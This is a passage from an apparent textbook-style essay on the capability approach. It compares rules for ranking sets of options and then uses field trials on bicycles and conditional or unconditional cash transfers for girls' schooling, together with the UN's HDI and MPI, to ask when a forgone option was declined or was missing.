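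The theorem's counting rule ignores how good the options are because of the no-choice axiom, which makes a woman who can only farm exactly as free as one who can only break stones. Foster tests the theorem by weakening the other two axioms. If adding a second option must merely not reduce freedom, the only rules left are counting and a useless rule that ranks all sets as equal. If independence holds when we add options but not when we remove them, we can also count up to some limit, such as five, and ignore any further options. None of these rules takes account of their quality. The no-choice axiom may be fair if we know nothing about the jobs, and Foster thinks this is the most natural way to read the theorem. But the people running a development programme usually know something about them.

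Counting options also requires someone to decide what makes an option separate. *The Capability Approach* mentions the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, which hardly matters to anyone studying health care. It also notes that some capabilities are bad, such as a husband's ability to beat his wife. If a government stopped prosecuting violent husbands, it would add an option to each husband's set, and a simple count would record this as progress.

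Some economists combine counting with the best-element rule, for example by comparing the best options first and counting only to break a tie. In the district, this method picks the quarry, because farming is the best option in both sets and the quarry set is larger. Sen proposed a more careful rule, under which *A* is at least as good as *B* if we can pair every option in *B* with a different option in *A* that is at least as good. The dismal options then no longer put the quarry ahead, but the rule can't rank the college against the quarry. The college set has too few options to match the quarry set's four, and nothing at the quarry is as good as studying. Foster calculates that with five options in all, none of them tied, Sen's rule leaves about 15 per cent of comparisons undecided.

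Counting seems to describe how people use the word "freedom". Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the insurance plans of two imaginary patients. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, with ratings for staff and comfort. Respondents said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better overall. A rule based mainly on the number of hospitals fitted the answers of 68 per cent of respondents when they judged freedom, but only 16 per cent when they judged which plan was better overall.

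The two judgements also differed when one plan had two good hospitals and the other had the same two plus a terrible one. Fifty-five per cent said the plan with the terrible hospital gave more freedom, but only 25 per cent thought it was the better plan. Another 28 per cent thought it was worse, perhaps because they worried that the patient would choose badly. If this last group is right, we can't even assume that a larger set of options is at least as good as a smaller one it contains.

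The survey doesn't support the best-element rule either. Of the respondents who had the chance, 85 per cent at least once preferred the plan with more freedom even though they thought its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. The order of the questions may explain some of this, since respondents had to think about freedom before giving their overall verdict. They were also judging on behalf of strangers. Still, 34 per cent of those who had the chance chose the freer plan at least once when they thought its best hospital was *worse*, which is hard to attribute to a mild prompt.

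### Tastes a person might come to have

Neither rule so far gives a good reason to value an unchosen option. Kreps (1979) gives one in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*: a person may not know in advance what she will want when she has to choose.

Kreps studied people who think a set is at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two sets combined to either of them alone. He showed that if such a person also meets a consistency condition, she ranks sets as if she were unsure of her future tastes and expected to choose the best option once she knew them. The condition is that if adding some options to a set gains her nothing, adding them to a larger set that contains it gains her nothing either. The economist Kenneth Arrow later put explicit probabilities into the model. If she will have taste *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, and *u*ⱼ(*a*) is the value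 of option *a* to her under that taste, then

*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*ⱼ · max *u*ⱼ(*a*), where each maximum is over the options in *A*.

Suppose a woman in the district now prefers farming, but isn't sure that she always will. With probability 0.8 she will still prefer it when she has to choose, and will value farming at 10 and studying at 4. With probability 0.2 she will prefer to study, and will value studying at 12 and farming at 5. If she can only farm, her set is worth

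0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

If she can farm or study, it is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4.

So the college adds 1.4, although she will probably never attend. Both sets are worth 10 if we judge them by her present taste alone. The quarry adds nothing if, whichever taste she has, she would rather farm than work there.

This depends on when she has to decide. If the college makes her commit before she knows what she will want, she will compare farming, worth 9 on average, with studying, worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. She will farm, and the college will have added nothing. A college that takes students at thirty as well as at eighteen may therefore widen women's capabilities much more than one with the same courses and a strict age limit.

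The probabilities and the values are both hard to know. If we doubled both values under the taste for studying, to 24 and 10, she would still make the same choices once she knew her taste, but the college would add 2.8 instead of 1.4. To defend one figure over the other, we would have to compare her gains as a person who loves farming with her gains as a person who loves books.

Foster describes a rule that avoids this problem. By this rule, *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* if, for every taste she might have, the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best in *B*. The college set therefore offers at least as much freedom as the quarry set, because the two are equally good if she prefers farming and the college set is better if she prefers studying. We don't need probabilities or comparisons between her possible selves to reach this result.

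But the rule often can't rank two sets. It can't rank {farm} against {study}, for example, and if some women might like loading lorries best, it can't rank the college against the quarry. Foster's solution is to count all the options in the district, including those outside the set, that the set can match. A set matches an option if, whichever of the possible tastes the woman has, it contains something she would find at least as good. If only one taste is possible, this count ranks sets by their best option, so ranking by the best option suits someone who is certain what the woman wants. If every taste is possible, it gives the same result as counting the options in the set, so simple counting suits someone who has no idea what she wants.

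| Rule | Farm only | Farm or study | Farm or three quarry jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best element, by her present taste | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average value over her possible tastes | 9 | 10.4 | 9 |
| Options the set makes up for | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Valuing sets by possible tastes gives the most sensible results here, but it doesn't capture everything Sen wanted. Under Kreps's model, an option has no value to a person who is sure to turn it down, so an Amish farmer who is certain he will never want to vote gets no value from the right to vote. Kreps explains why we should keep options open when we are unsure what we will want, but Sen thinks options can matter even when we are sure. A programme that uses Kreps's model will therefore tend to undervalue the options of people with firm convictions.

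### Whose possible tastes should count

The college's value depends heavily on the 0.2 probability that the woman will want to study, and it isn't clear where that number should come from. The district could ask the women, but if no woman there has ever been to college, perhaps only 2 in 100 will say they might like to go, because their preferences have adapted to having few options. The college would then add only 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 for the average woman, and the money would go instead to a district where women are already used to studying.

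A worse problem is that the value of a set can rise without anyone gaining a new option. Suppose that instead of building anything, the district runs a campaign to persuade girls that farming is the only proper work for a woman. If it succeeds completely, every woman will be certain to prefer farming, and {farm} will be worth 10 instead of 9. That increase is more than two-thirds of the gain from the college.

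An evaluator can rule this out by using the same tastes to judge the district before and after a programme, so that no one gets credit for making people want less, but she still has to decide which tastes to use.

One answer is to include every taste that a person could reasonably have in the circumstances, whether or not anyone in the district has it. The economist Robert Sugden calls these potential preferences. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, someone could reasonably prefer a good apple to a good orange, or the reverse, but not a rotten apple to a good one. Including potential preferences protects the women from the effects of their own deprivation, since wanting to study is plainly reasonable. But an official who decides which tastes are reasonable has a good deal of power. He might decide that nobody could reasonably want to herd goats, and then see no loss when a dam floods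 the pasture. The objection that Nussbaum's list favours some ways of living over others would also apply to his list of tastes.

Another answer draws on *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, where Cote (2021) argues that freedom is valuable partly because it helps us improve our preferences. If so, a woman's tastes after she has had the chance to study are better evidence than her earlier ones. The district can't observe her later tastes in advance, but it can look at women from similar families in a place that has had a college for some years. Suppose half of them prefer to study and the values are the same as before. Then {farm} is worth 7.5 and {farm, study} is worth 11, so the college adds 3.5 instead of 1.4.

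This seems the best approach where the data exist. The other women's tastes have been shaped too, by teachers and by friends who went to college, but those women also know what farming is like, while the women in the first district have had no chance to find out about studying. Overestimating how many women want to study also seems less harmful than underestimating it. If the district overestimates, it will waste money on empty classrooms, but nobody will be forced to study. If it underestimates, some women will spend their lives farming when they would much rather have done something else.

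### When the value of an option depends on the others

The best-element rule and Kreps's model both assume that, for a person with a given taste, each option has a value that doesn't depend on what else is available. If farming is worth 10, it is worth 10 whether or not there is a college. Anyone who chooses by fixed values obeys Property α, the rule that removing unchosen options should not change a choice, because if *x* is at least as good as everything in a set, it is at least as good as everything in any smaller set that contains it.

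Sen's newspaper reader, who gives up *The Times* once the government bans every other paper, breaks this rule. No fixed values could explain his choice, because *The Times* would have to be better than reading nothing before the ban and worse after it. Yet he has a good reason, since reading *The Times* was a free choice before the ban and now means going along with the censor. Anyone who cares about freedom may find that an option changes in this way when the alternatives disappear.

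Sen's notation *x/S* treats *The Times* chosen from a full newsstand and *The Times* chosen under censorship as two different options. The reader then no longer violates property α, but Sen admits that this is because the property now "demands nothing at all". Each option belongs to only one set, so the same option never appears in a smaller set where we could check whether it is still chosen.

Giving up Property α is a serious loss for an evaluator. If most women in a district with a college choose to farm, the property lets her infer that they would also farm if the college closed. She could not infer this without it, since some of them might be so angry about the closure that they would leave the district.

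A compromise is to include in an option's description only the facts about the alternatives that people care about. "Farming after the college expelled all women" is then a different option from "farming where there is a college", but farming doesn't become a new option whenever the college drops a course in accounting. Property α would apply again in ordinary cases. The evaluator would have to ask people why an option disappeared as well as whether they used it. She can find this out, though the answer may be complicated.

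### Options that may not last

All of these rules treat an option as either in the set or not. But a college may run out of money, and a woman who can farm today may lose her land next year. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that the security of people's functionings matters as well as what they can achieve now. If two women both have jobs and enough to eat, but one could lose her job tomorrow, she is worse off than the other, even if she never loses it.

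The value of an option that may not last depends on what people give up to use it, so multiplying its value by the probability that it will last can overstate what it adds. Suppose that a woman who leaves her farm to study will have neither a harvest nor a diploma if the college closes, and that this outcome is worth only 2 to her. If she wants to study and the college has probability *q* of surviving, studying is worth 12*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to her, while farming is worth 5. Studying is the better choice only if *q* is greater than 0.3. With an even chance of survival, studying is worth 7 and the college adds 0.2 × (7 − 5) = 0.4, whereas multiplying its full value of 1.4 by one half would give 0.7. If the chance is one in four, farming is the better choice even if she wants to study, and the college adds nothing.

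Wolff and de-Shalit point out that someone may protect one functioning by putting others at risk. A mother might skip meals or borrow against her land to keep paying her daughter's school fees. A survey that asked only whether the daughter could go to school would record that option, but not what her mother gave up or risked to keep it.

Security may also involve more than probability. Cote distinguishes an option's accessibility from its robustness. An option is less accessible if the person would find it hard to carry through, and less robust if a small change in the world would be enough for her to lose it. The subjects of Pettit's benevolent ruler may be almost certain to keep their hospitals, because he is kind and in good health. But they would lose them if he changed his mind, and Cote wants a measure of freedom to reflect that. His proposal requires estimating how much the world would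 have to change for the option to disappear, which is harder than estimating a probability. A programme could still make a rough start by asking who can withdraw the option and whether anyone could stop them.

A programme can widen people's capabilities without adding any options, by making the existing ones more secure. A law that guarantees a college's funding for ten years doesn't change the list of courses, so a count of options before and after would show no progress. But a woman who had been afraid to give up her farm might now enrol.

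## Designing a programme that adds options: evidence from field trials

After a district decides which option is most worth adding, it still has to make that option available to people. Opening a college doesn't help a woman who can't pay the fees or lives too far away. Economists have studied several programmes that used cash or bicycles to get more children into school. In Malawi and Morocco, they also compared payments that required a child to attend school with payments that left the decision to the family.

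### From a capability to a design

Suppose a district has a secondary school, but hardly any girls from the outlying villages attend. A programme that aims at capabilities could work through five steps:

1. *Name the capability.* "Being able to finish secondary school while living at home" is more useful than "education", because it rules out a boarding school for girls who also have to look after a sick parent.
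2. *Find the missing conversion factor.* Staff ask families what would have to change before a girl could attend. The answer may be the distance, the fees, the lack of a toilet or a father's permission.
3. *Supply it.* The help has to remove the obstacle that families actually face. A scholarship is little use to a girl whose road floods every winter.
4. *Attach no requirement to use it,* unless an exception applies, such as the one for young children.
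5. *Keep exit possible.* A girl can stop attending without losing anything except the lessons, and she can come back.

A programme with an attendance target could take the first three steps in the same way. It would probably depart from the fourth, because a requirement usually raises attendance, and from the fifth, because every girl who leaves makes the target harder to meet.

In *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015) asked families in rural Morocco why their children had dropped out of primary school. The three main reasons were that the school was too far away or hard to reach, the family was short of money, or the child didn't want to go. A cash programme did not reduce the number of dropouts that families blamed on distance. A ministry that had looked only at the total number of dropouts might have expected cash to help all of them.

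### Bicycles in Bihar

In the Indian state of Bihar, distance was a major reason girls did not continue to secondary school. The state government gave bicycles to girls who did continue, and *Cycling to School* (Muralidharan and Prakash, 2017) uses a large household survey to estimate the effect.

Nobody had assigned the bicycles at random, and girls' enrolment might have risen without them. Muralidharan and Prakash therefore measured how much more enrolment had risen among girls than among boys in Bihar. They then subtracted the same difference in the neighbouring state of Jharkhand. Economists call this a *triple difference*:

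effect = (girls' change − boys' change in Bihar) − (girls' change − boys' change in Jharkhand).

The method works if, without the bicycles, the gap between girls and boys would have changed by the same amount in both states.

By this estimate, the programme raised girls' enrolment in secondary school at the usual age by 32 per cent and narrowed the gap between girls and boys by 40 per cent. The number of girls who sat the secondary school certificate exam rose by 18 per cent, and the number who passed rose by 12 per cent.

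Most of the increase in enrolment came from villages farther from a secondary school. This is the best evidence that the bicycles made it possible for girls to get to school. If families had enrolled their daughters just to get a free bicycle, enrolment should have risen as much in villages close to a school.

The offer did have a condition, since girls who left after primary school got no bicycle. A programme that followed the fourth step strictly would give one to every girl of the right age, including those who would rather ride to a job. That would cost more, and a government with a limited budget can reasonably start with girls who face a long journey to school. The condition is also much milder than a monthly attendance check, because a girl is unlikely to lose her bicycle for missing a week of lessons.

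As in Sen's example of the two bicycles, a girl with a disability may need something else, such as a bus.

### Cash in Malawi, with and without a condition

Money was the missing factor for many families in southern Malawi. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) reports an experiment there in 2008 and 2009 that tested what a condition adds to a cash payment. The participants were 2,284 girls and young women in Zomba District who were aged 13 to 22, had never married and were in school when the study began.

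The researchers randomly assigned whole areas to one of three groups. In 46 areas, 506 girls were offered monthly cash on condition that they attended school. In 27 areas, 283 girls were offered cash with no condition. The other 1,495 girls, in 88 areas, received no offer.

Parents received between $4 and $10 a month, and the girls between $1 and $5, which they drew in a public lottery. The average total of $10 was nearly a tenth of the average Malawian household's consumption. In the conditional group, a girl who attended less than 80 per cent of school days in a month lost the next month's payment. She could return to regular attendance and get the payments back. In the unconditional group, girls only had to turn up to collect the money.

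The programme also paid secondary school fees for girls in the conditional group and gave families in the unconditional group about the same amount in extra cash. So the condition was the main difference between the two offers.

After two years, the condition had produced better results for schooling and worse results for marriage and pregnancy:

| Outcome | No cash | Change with conditional cash | Change with unconditional cash |
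|---|---|---|---|
| Terms enrolled, out of six | 4.79 | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| English test, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| Ever married | 18.0% | −1.2 points | −7.9 points |
| Ever pregnant | 24.7% | +2.9 points | −6.7 points |

Conditional cash had no detectable effect on marriage or pregnancy, and unconditional cash had none on English. Unconditional cash kept some girls in school, but it raised enrolment only 43 per cent as much as conditional cash did.

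The enrolment figures in the table come from teachers. The girls' own answers gave the opposite ranking, with a gain of 0.41 terms from unconditional cash and 0.23 from conditional cash. The researchers then checked the girls' answers for one term against the school registers. Of the girls without cash who said they had been enrolled, 17 per cent had never attended that term. Girls with unconditional cash exaggerated just as often, but girls with conditional cash did so less than half as often, perhaps because they knew that someone was already checking. An evaluator who relied on the girls' answers would have concluded that the condition was counterproductive.

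### Girls who left school anyway

The payments that kept more girls in school did less to prevent early marriage, because many girls left school whichever offer they received.

In early 2010, just after the programme ended, only about 1 per cent of the girls in the study who were still in school had ever married. Among girls who had left school, the figure was 47 per cent in the group without cash and 51 per cent in the conditional group, but only 25 per cent in the unconditional group. Families in the conditional group lost the money when a girl left school, while those in the unconditional group kept receiving it, which seems to have let girls put off marriage.

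Comparing only the girls who left school is less reliable than comparing the whole groups, because the cash may have affected which girls left. This probably makes little difference for the unconditional group, where the share of girls in school at that point was the same as in the group that received no cash.

Baird and colleagues used the enrolment rates to estimate the sizes of three groups. About 61 per cent of girls would be in school with unconditional cash or even with no cash. Another 8 per cent would stay only if the cash depended on it. The remaining 31 per cent would leave even then, so the condition cut them off from the cash.

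The target partly determines whether that is a good exchange. An official with an attendance target would see the 8 per cent as the programme's success and the 31 per cent as girls it had failed to keep. An official who aimed at capabilities would also ask what the 31 per cent could do after leaving school. Baird and colleagues report that about a quarter of the girls who were sexually active when the study began had started a relationship because they needed the man's help or wanted gifts or money. A few dollars a month may have allowed some girls like them to refuse such relationships.

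If the aim is enrolment, conditional transfers cost less. The smallest conditional offer, $5 a month in total, raised enrolment as much as larger ones did. To match it without a condition, the programme would have had to pay parents more than $10. The conditional programme also made fewer payments, averaging 14 of a possible 20 per girl, compared with 18 in the unconditional group. But part of this saving came from not paying girls who had left school and were at high risk of early marriage.

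Many girls who received the unconditional offer had friends in the conditional group and knew that the programme was meant to support schooling. Most seem to have understood that they would keep the money if they left school, since only one of the fifteen whom the researchers later interviewed had feared losing it. But the same cash might have done less for enrolment in a district where nobody connected it with education.

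### After the payments stopped

The gains from unconditional cash mostly disappeared once it ended. In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) interviewed the young women again in 2012, more than two years after the last payment. Marriages and pregnancies had risen sharply in the unconditional group as soon as the programme finished. By 2012, these women were as likely to have married or been pregnant as those who had never received cash, and they had the same number of children.

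Those who had married had done so about half a year later on average. They also scored lower on an index of empowerment, which covered self-esteem, social participation, aspirations and what they wanted for their children's education. The lower score is worrying, but the evidence for it is weak, because the researchers tested fourteen main outcomes and the result is no longer statistically significant after they correct for that number.

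Conditional cash did no better in the long run for girls who had been in school at the start. Its early effects on schooling had faded too, perhaps because most of these girls would have done quite well without it. By 2012, 88 per cent of those who never received cash had finished primary school.

Only the young women who had already left school when the study began made lasting gains. The researchers offered them conditional cash, and many went back to school. By 2012, they had completed about 0.6 more years of school than similar women who did not get the cash, were 10.7 percentage points less likely to have married, and had fewer children. But they did not earn more, and were no healthier or more empowered.

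None of the women who had left school were offered unconditional cash, so we can't tell how much of their gain came from the condition. Cash alone might have brought some of them back. But unconditional cash had done little lasting good for the girls already in school, and it probably wouldn't have done much more for those who had left.

These results support the view that it matters how secure an option is, as well as whether it exists. Girls who had left school could afford to stay single while the payments lasted, but many married soon after the payments stopped. Data collected only up to the end of 2009 would have shown a large gain, though many of the girls had only postponed marriage.

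Postponement can still be valuable to a girl of fifteen, and it may have helped some of the next generation. Children born to women in the unconditional group during the programme were taller for their age than other children, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory because the cash also affected which women had children and when.

Baird and colleagues found similarly mixed long-run results elsewhere in their 2019 review. Cash programmes, most of them conditional, often increased young people's schooling, but the effects on their skills, work and income varied a good deal. In one of the more encouraging results, women who had grown up with Mexico's conditional programme were more likely to work and earned more.

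### A label instead of a condition

Morocco's Ministry of Education tried something between a conditional and an unconditional cash transfer. Its programme, Tayssir, paid families in poor rural areas between $8 and $13 a month for each child of primary school age. The average household could receive payments worth about 5 per cent of its monthly consumption, which is low for a programme of this kind.

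Benhassine and colleagues worked with the ministry to randomly assign 320 groups of neighbouring schools to receive cash payments or not. In some areas that received cash, families lost a month's payment if a child missed school more than four times that month. In the others, payments did not depend on attendance, but the ministry labelled them as help with education. Headmasters signed families up at the school, and the leaflets showed children at their desks. The researchers also varied whether mothers or fathers received the money.

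After two years, labelled cash paid to fathers had raised school attendance by 7.4 percentage points, compared with a rate of 73.7 per cent in the areas without cash. Among children who had been in the first four grades at the start, the dropout rate fell from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. The researchers confirmed attendance through surprise visits to schools.

Adding the condition reduced the effect slightly, by about 2 points. The reduction was largest among girls who had already dropped out. Labelled cash paid to fathers brought an extra 11 per cent of these girls back to school, while conditional cash paid to fathers brought back almost none. This is probably because some families, or the teachers who were supposed to sign them up, expected these girls to miss too many days and so didn't complete the sign-up.

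The trial was not a good test of how a condition works when everyone understands it. By the end of the second year, only about 15 per cent of parents in the conditional areas knew that payments depended on attendance, while 12 per cent in the labelled areas wrongly believed the same. Enrolled children attended about 95 per cent of the time anyway, so few families lost a payment. Benhassine and colleagues cite a Brazilian programme that strictly enforced its condition. Attendance there improved after families received warnings and improved further after they lost money.

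The results from Morocco also differ from those of an experiment in Burkina Faso by Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga. There, conditional and unconditional cash had similar effects overall, but conditional cash seemed to do more for girls and for children who were out of school at the start. The unconditional cash had no education label, which may be why it did less for these children than the labelled cash did in Morocco.

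Labelled cash adds an option without requiring anyone to use it, but it was not entirely neutral. Headmasters enrolled children in school when signing them up for the money. The programme also led parents to expect higher earnings for girls who stayed in school, and fewer families said that a child had dropped out because he or she didn't want to attend.

Changing beliefs can widen a girl's options if her father keeps her at home because he wrongly thinks school is useless. Benhassine and colleagues think that parents still underestimated the benefits of schooling after the programme, which suggests that the programme mostly corrected an error. But parents also began to rate their local schools more highly, although the programme had not improved them, so that part of the change looks more like the effect of successful advertising.

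The label saved only $3 per child per year in administration, which cost $10 with the label and $13 with the condition. An extra year of schooling cost about $4,200 with the label and $4,000 with the condition, so the case for the label in Morocco rests mainly on the children whom the condition put off.

### What enrolment reveals about options

These studies measured enrolments, exam passes, marriages and pregnancies, which are functionings. They did not measure capabilities directly, so any claim that the programmes widened girls' options is an inference.

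When a programme raises enrolment without requiring it, we can infer fairly safely that it gave some families an option they had lacked. Families in Malawi who received unconditional cash could have kept their daughters at home and spent the money on something else, so if more girls went to school, the cash had probably removed an obstacle for some families. The same reasoning applies less cleanly to the distant villages in Bihar, because families there had to enrol a girl to get the bicycle.

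When cash is conditional on schooling, enrolment may rise because the money makes school affordable or because families don't want to lose the money. The 8 per cent of girls in Malawi who stayed in school only because of the condition stayed for the second reason. Unconditional cash would have given their families the same money for school, but the families would have used it differently.

If enrolment doesn't rise at all, we can't tell whether the girls turned down a real chance to attend or never had one.

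The fall in early marriage is also difficult to interpret, because girls may have been more able to refuse a husband, or their parents may no longer have needed to marry them off. In the unconditional group, each extra dollar a month for the parents cut the chance that their daughter would marry by 1.7 percentage points. The estimated effect of an extra dollar for the girl was similar, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The money affected when girls married, but we don't know how much say they had in the decision.

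### The case for conditions

If we look only at the household, unconditional cash gives it at least as many options as conditional cash. Let *c* be the payment. With a condition, the household can choose between

{school and *c*, no school and no money}.

Without one, it can choose between

{school and *c*, no school and *c*}.

Unconditional cash gives a household every option it would have if the cash were conditional on schooling, plus the option of taking the money without sending a child to school. A household that wants neither school nor money can still give the cash away. Anyone who defends a condition therefore has to explain why the household should have fewer options.

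The best explanation is that parents are choosing for someone else. When a father takes his twelve-year-old daughter out of school, he uses his freedom and reduces hers. If the programme's payment is conditional on her attendance, he loses money by doing so. The condition is also gentler than a compulsory-schooling law, because a family that doesn't comply is no poorer than it would be without the programme.

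But if a father takes his daughter out of school despite the condition, she loses the money as well as the lessons. In Malawi, girls seem to have needed the money most after they left school. The condition penalises her for a decision that may not have been hers. Designers who impose it also assume that parents are choosing badly, when the parents may simply be poor. Baird and colleagues point out that a lack of money for school can't justify a condition by itself, because unconditional cash solves that problem too. Designers need evidence of another problem, such as parents not knowing what school is worth.

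Baird and colleagues found no evidence that girls and their parents wanted different things for the girls' education, but I would not rely much on this finding. Their experiment could show that moving money from parents to daughters made no difference, but every parent and every girl received something, and it is hard to detect disagreement within a family by varying how ten dollars is split. A programme should find out who decides about schooling in the families it serves, since the case for a condition is much stronger if fathers are overruling their daughters.

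Conditions may also help the weaker side in a household argument. A mother who wants her daughter to stay in school can tell her husband that the family will lose the payment if the girl leaves. Sometimes the parents are the weaker side in an argument with their child. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn and Lucas Coffman, who studied families in Brazilian favelas, argue that some parents want their children to attend school but can't make them.

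However, paying a family on the condition that a girl attends school strengthens the position of whoever wants her there, who may not be the girl herself. If a seventeen-year-old has good reasons to leave, the payment gives her parents a financial reason to stop her. She is formally free to go, but her younger brothers may eat less if she does, so leaving is much harder than it looks in the programme's rules. Paying a girl's school fees directly or giving her a bicycle would help her study if she wants to, without making her family's income depend on her attendance.

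In an experiment in Morocco, it made almost no difference whether mothers or fathers were assigned the money. Only a third of the assigned mothers usually collected it alone, compared with about 70 per cent of the fathers, so the experiment may not have given mothers much more control.

The third argument for conditions is political. Taxpayers who get nothing from a cash programme may be more willing to fund it if recipients have to do something in return. This is a serious argument when the alternative is no programme, because conditional cash still gives a family more options than no cash.

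Satisfying taxpayers is a reason to accept a condition, but it isn't evidence that the condition is good for the girls. Politicians may also be able to satisfy taxpayers by labelling the money with its purpose, and evidence about how families spend cash might reassure some voters. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment in Mexico by the economist Jesse Cunha, who compared food parcels with cash of equal value. Families who received cash ate food that was just as nutritious, and their children were just as healthy. Neither the Malawi nor the Morocco study tested what voters would accept, so a government that says it must impose a condition should at least have asked them.

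### A payment in two parts

The results from Malawi suggest a compromise that the researchers didn't try. A programme could pay every family with a teenage daughter a basic amount whether or not she is in school, and add a bonus if she attends. The smallest conditional payment in Malawi raised enrolment as much as larger ones, so a small bonus might be enough. If a girl left school, her family would lose only the bonus, and the basic payment could help her put off marriage. The main risk is that families already receiving the basic payment would care less about the bonus.

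The bonus is easier to defend for younger girls. Among girls in Malawi who were under sixteen when the trial began, conditional cash produced better English scores than unconditional cash. That advantage disappeared among older girls, for whom unconditional cash did much more to prevent marriage and pregnancy. The condition still kept more of the older girls enrolled, but a seventeen-year-old is better able to judge whether school is worth her time. The district could therefore offer the bonus for the twelve-year-old and give her older sister the full amount with no condition.

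The same design could fail elsewhere. In Malawi, poverty seems to push parents to marry their daughters early. In Bangladesh, the bride's family pays a dowry, which tends to rise as she gets older. Baird and colleagues warn that unconditional cash might not delay marriage there and might even bring it forward. A programme there would have to look for the missing factor again before copying the payments.

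The programme would also have to plan for when its funding ends. Reducing payments gradually might avoid the sudden rise in marriages that followed the last payment in Malawi, though nobody has shown this. A district with only two years of funding might do better to spend it on something that lasts longer, such as bicycles or a school closer to the villages.

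## How to tell a declined option from a missing one

When a programme provides a service and hardly anyone uses it, staff have to work out whether people are turning down an option or never had one. The attendance register would look the same either way. If a rural clinic has a nurse and plenty of medicine but no patients, the villagers may be healthy, or content to treat a fever at home. They may want to come but be unable to, because of the fee or because a husband forbids it. Or clinics may have turned them away so often that they no longer expect anyone to treat them.

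People who have stopped expecting help are the easiest to overlook, because they may not report any obstacle. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband abused her. At one time Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something that wives put up with. She hadn't chosen to go without protection. It had not occurred to her that she had rights and that her husband was violating them, so a nearby police station would have made little difference.

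### What an attendance figure leaves open

Let *c* be the share of sick people who could use the clinic, and *t* the share of those people who do use it. The share of all sick people who come is then

*a* = *c* × *t*.

If 30 of every 100 sick people come, *a* is 0.3. Perhaps only 30 could come and all of them did, or perhaps all 100 could and 70 chose not to. Counting the patients more carefully would only give a more accurate *a*, so an evaluator has to learn about *c* or *t* in some other way.

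Attendance over time is just as ambiguous. If the clinic halves its fee and the same 30 people come, some of those who stayed at home may still have gained the option of going. Sen calls it a non sequitur to infer that a person's freedom hasn't changed because her choice hasn't.

Attendance, or any other achievement, is a good guide to capability when *t* is close to 1. Sen defended using life expectancy on this ground. Sen (2000), in *Development as Freedom*, writes of "the capability to live really long", and we can learn a lot from death rates about who has it. If a district's children are dying of measles, we don't need a survey to know that they didn't choose to die.

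Achievements may also be the best information available when *t* has little meaning. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, mentions small children, severely disabled people and patients in intensive care. She adds that an adult's options often depend on someone else's decisions, such as a spouse's, which makes them hard to measure directly. A woman may not know whether she could take a job until she tells her husband she has found one.

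### What the two United Nations indices record

The two best-known measures inspired by the capability approach consist mostly of achievements. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes its Human Development Index, in documentation reproduced in Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026), as a summary of "average achievement". It combines scores for health, education and standard of living:

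HDI = (health × education × standard of living)^(1/3).

The health score comes from life expectancy and the education score from years of schooling, both of which are functionings. The standard-of-living score comes from national income per head, which is a resource.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index looks at households. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries and finds 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, or 18.9 per cent of their population. The index has ten indicators, including these:

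| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | no member who is old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| School attendance | a child of an age for the first eight classes is not at school | 1/6 |
| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
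| Drinking water | it has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |

The water indicator comes closest to recording an option, since it concerns access. The fuel indicator records what people do, so a family that owns a gas stove but prefers to bake bread over wood counts as deprived.

A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations. According to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), a household's members are poor if they are deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators. The index is *H* × *A*, where *H* is the share of people who are poor and *A* is the average score among them.

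Alkire, who developed this method with James Foster, thinks the one-third cutoff can make the index a rough measure of capability. A few people will go without something by choice, and the cutoff allows for this by excluding households that score below a third. If an adult fasts until he is undernourished, his household scores 1/6. If the family also cooks with wood, it scores 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, which is still below the cutoff.

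For this interpretation to work, nearly everyone must want the things on the list, and the cutoff must roughly match the amount people would give up voluntarily. Alkire admits that a fixed allowance is crude, because this amount may vary. The allowance also can't distinguish the man who fasts from a father who keeps his daughter out of school. Both households score 1/6, so the index counts neither as poor, although only the daughter has lost an option.

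The index is still good at identifying very poor people, because hardly anyone chooses to be undernourished, unschooled and without clean water all at once. More than half of the people it identifies are children (617 million), and for children a government should usually aim at the outcome. The attendance indicator also stops at the age for finishing class eight, so a seventeen-year-old who turns down a school place doesn't affect it. But the staff of the empty clinic need to know about particular adults and a particular service, and neither index was designed for that.

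### Asking people why they go without

The easiest way to tell a declined option from a missing one is to ask people. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley's 1983 *Breadline Britain* survey showed people a list of ordinary possessions and activities, such as a warm waterproof coat. Anyone who lacked an item could answer that they didn't want it or that they couldn't afford it. Their answers separated many declined options from missing ones, at least where the obstacle was money.

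Health surveys include similar questions. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2005–06, women who had given birth outside a health facility could give more than one reason for not using one. About 72 per cent said that going to a facility wasn't necessary, while 26 per cent said it cost too much. An official might have concluded that most of these women were declining an option they had.

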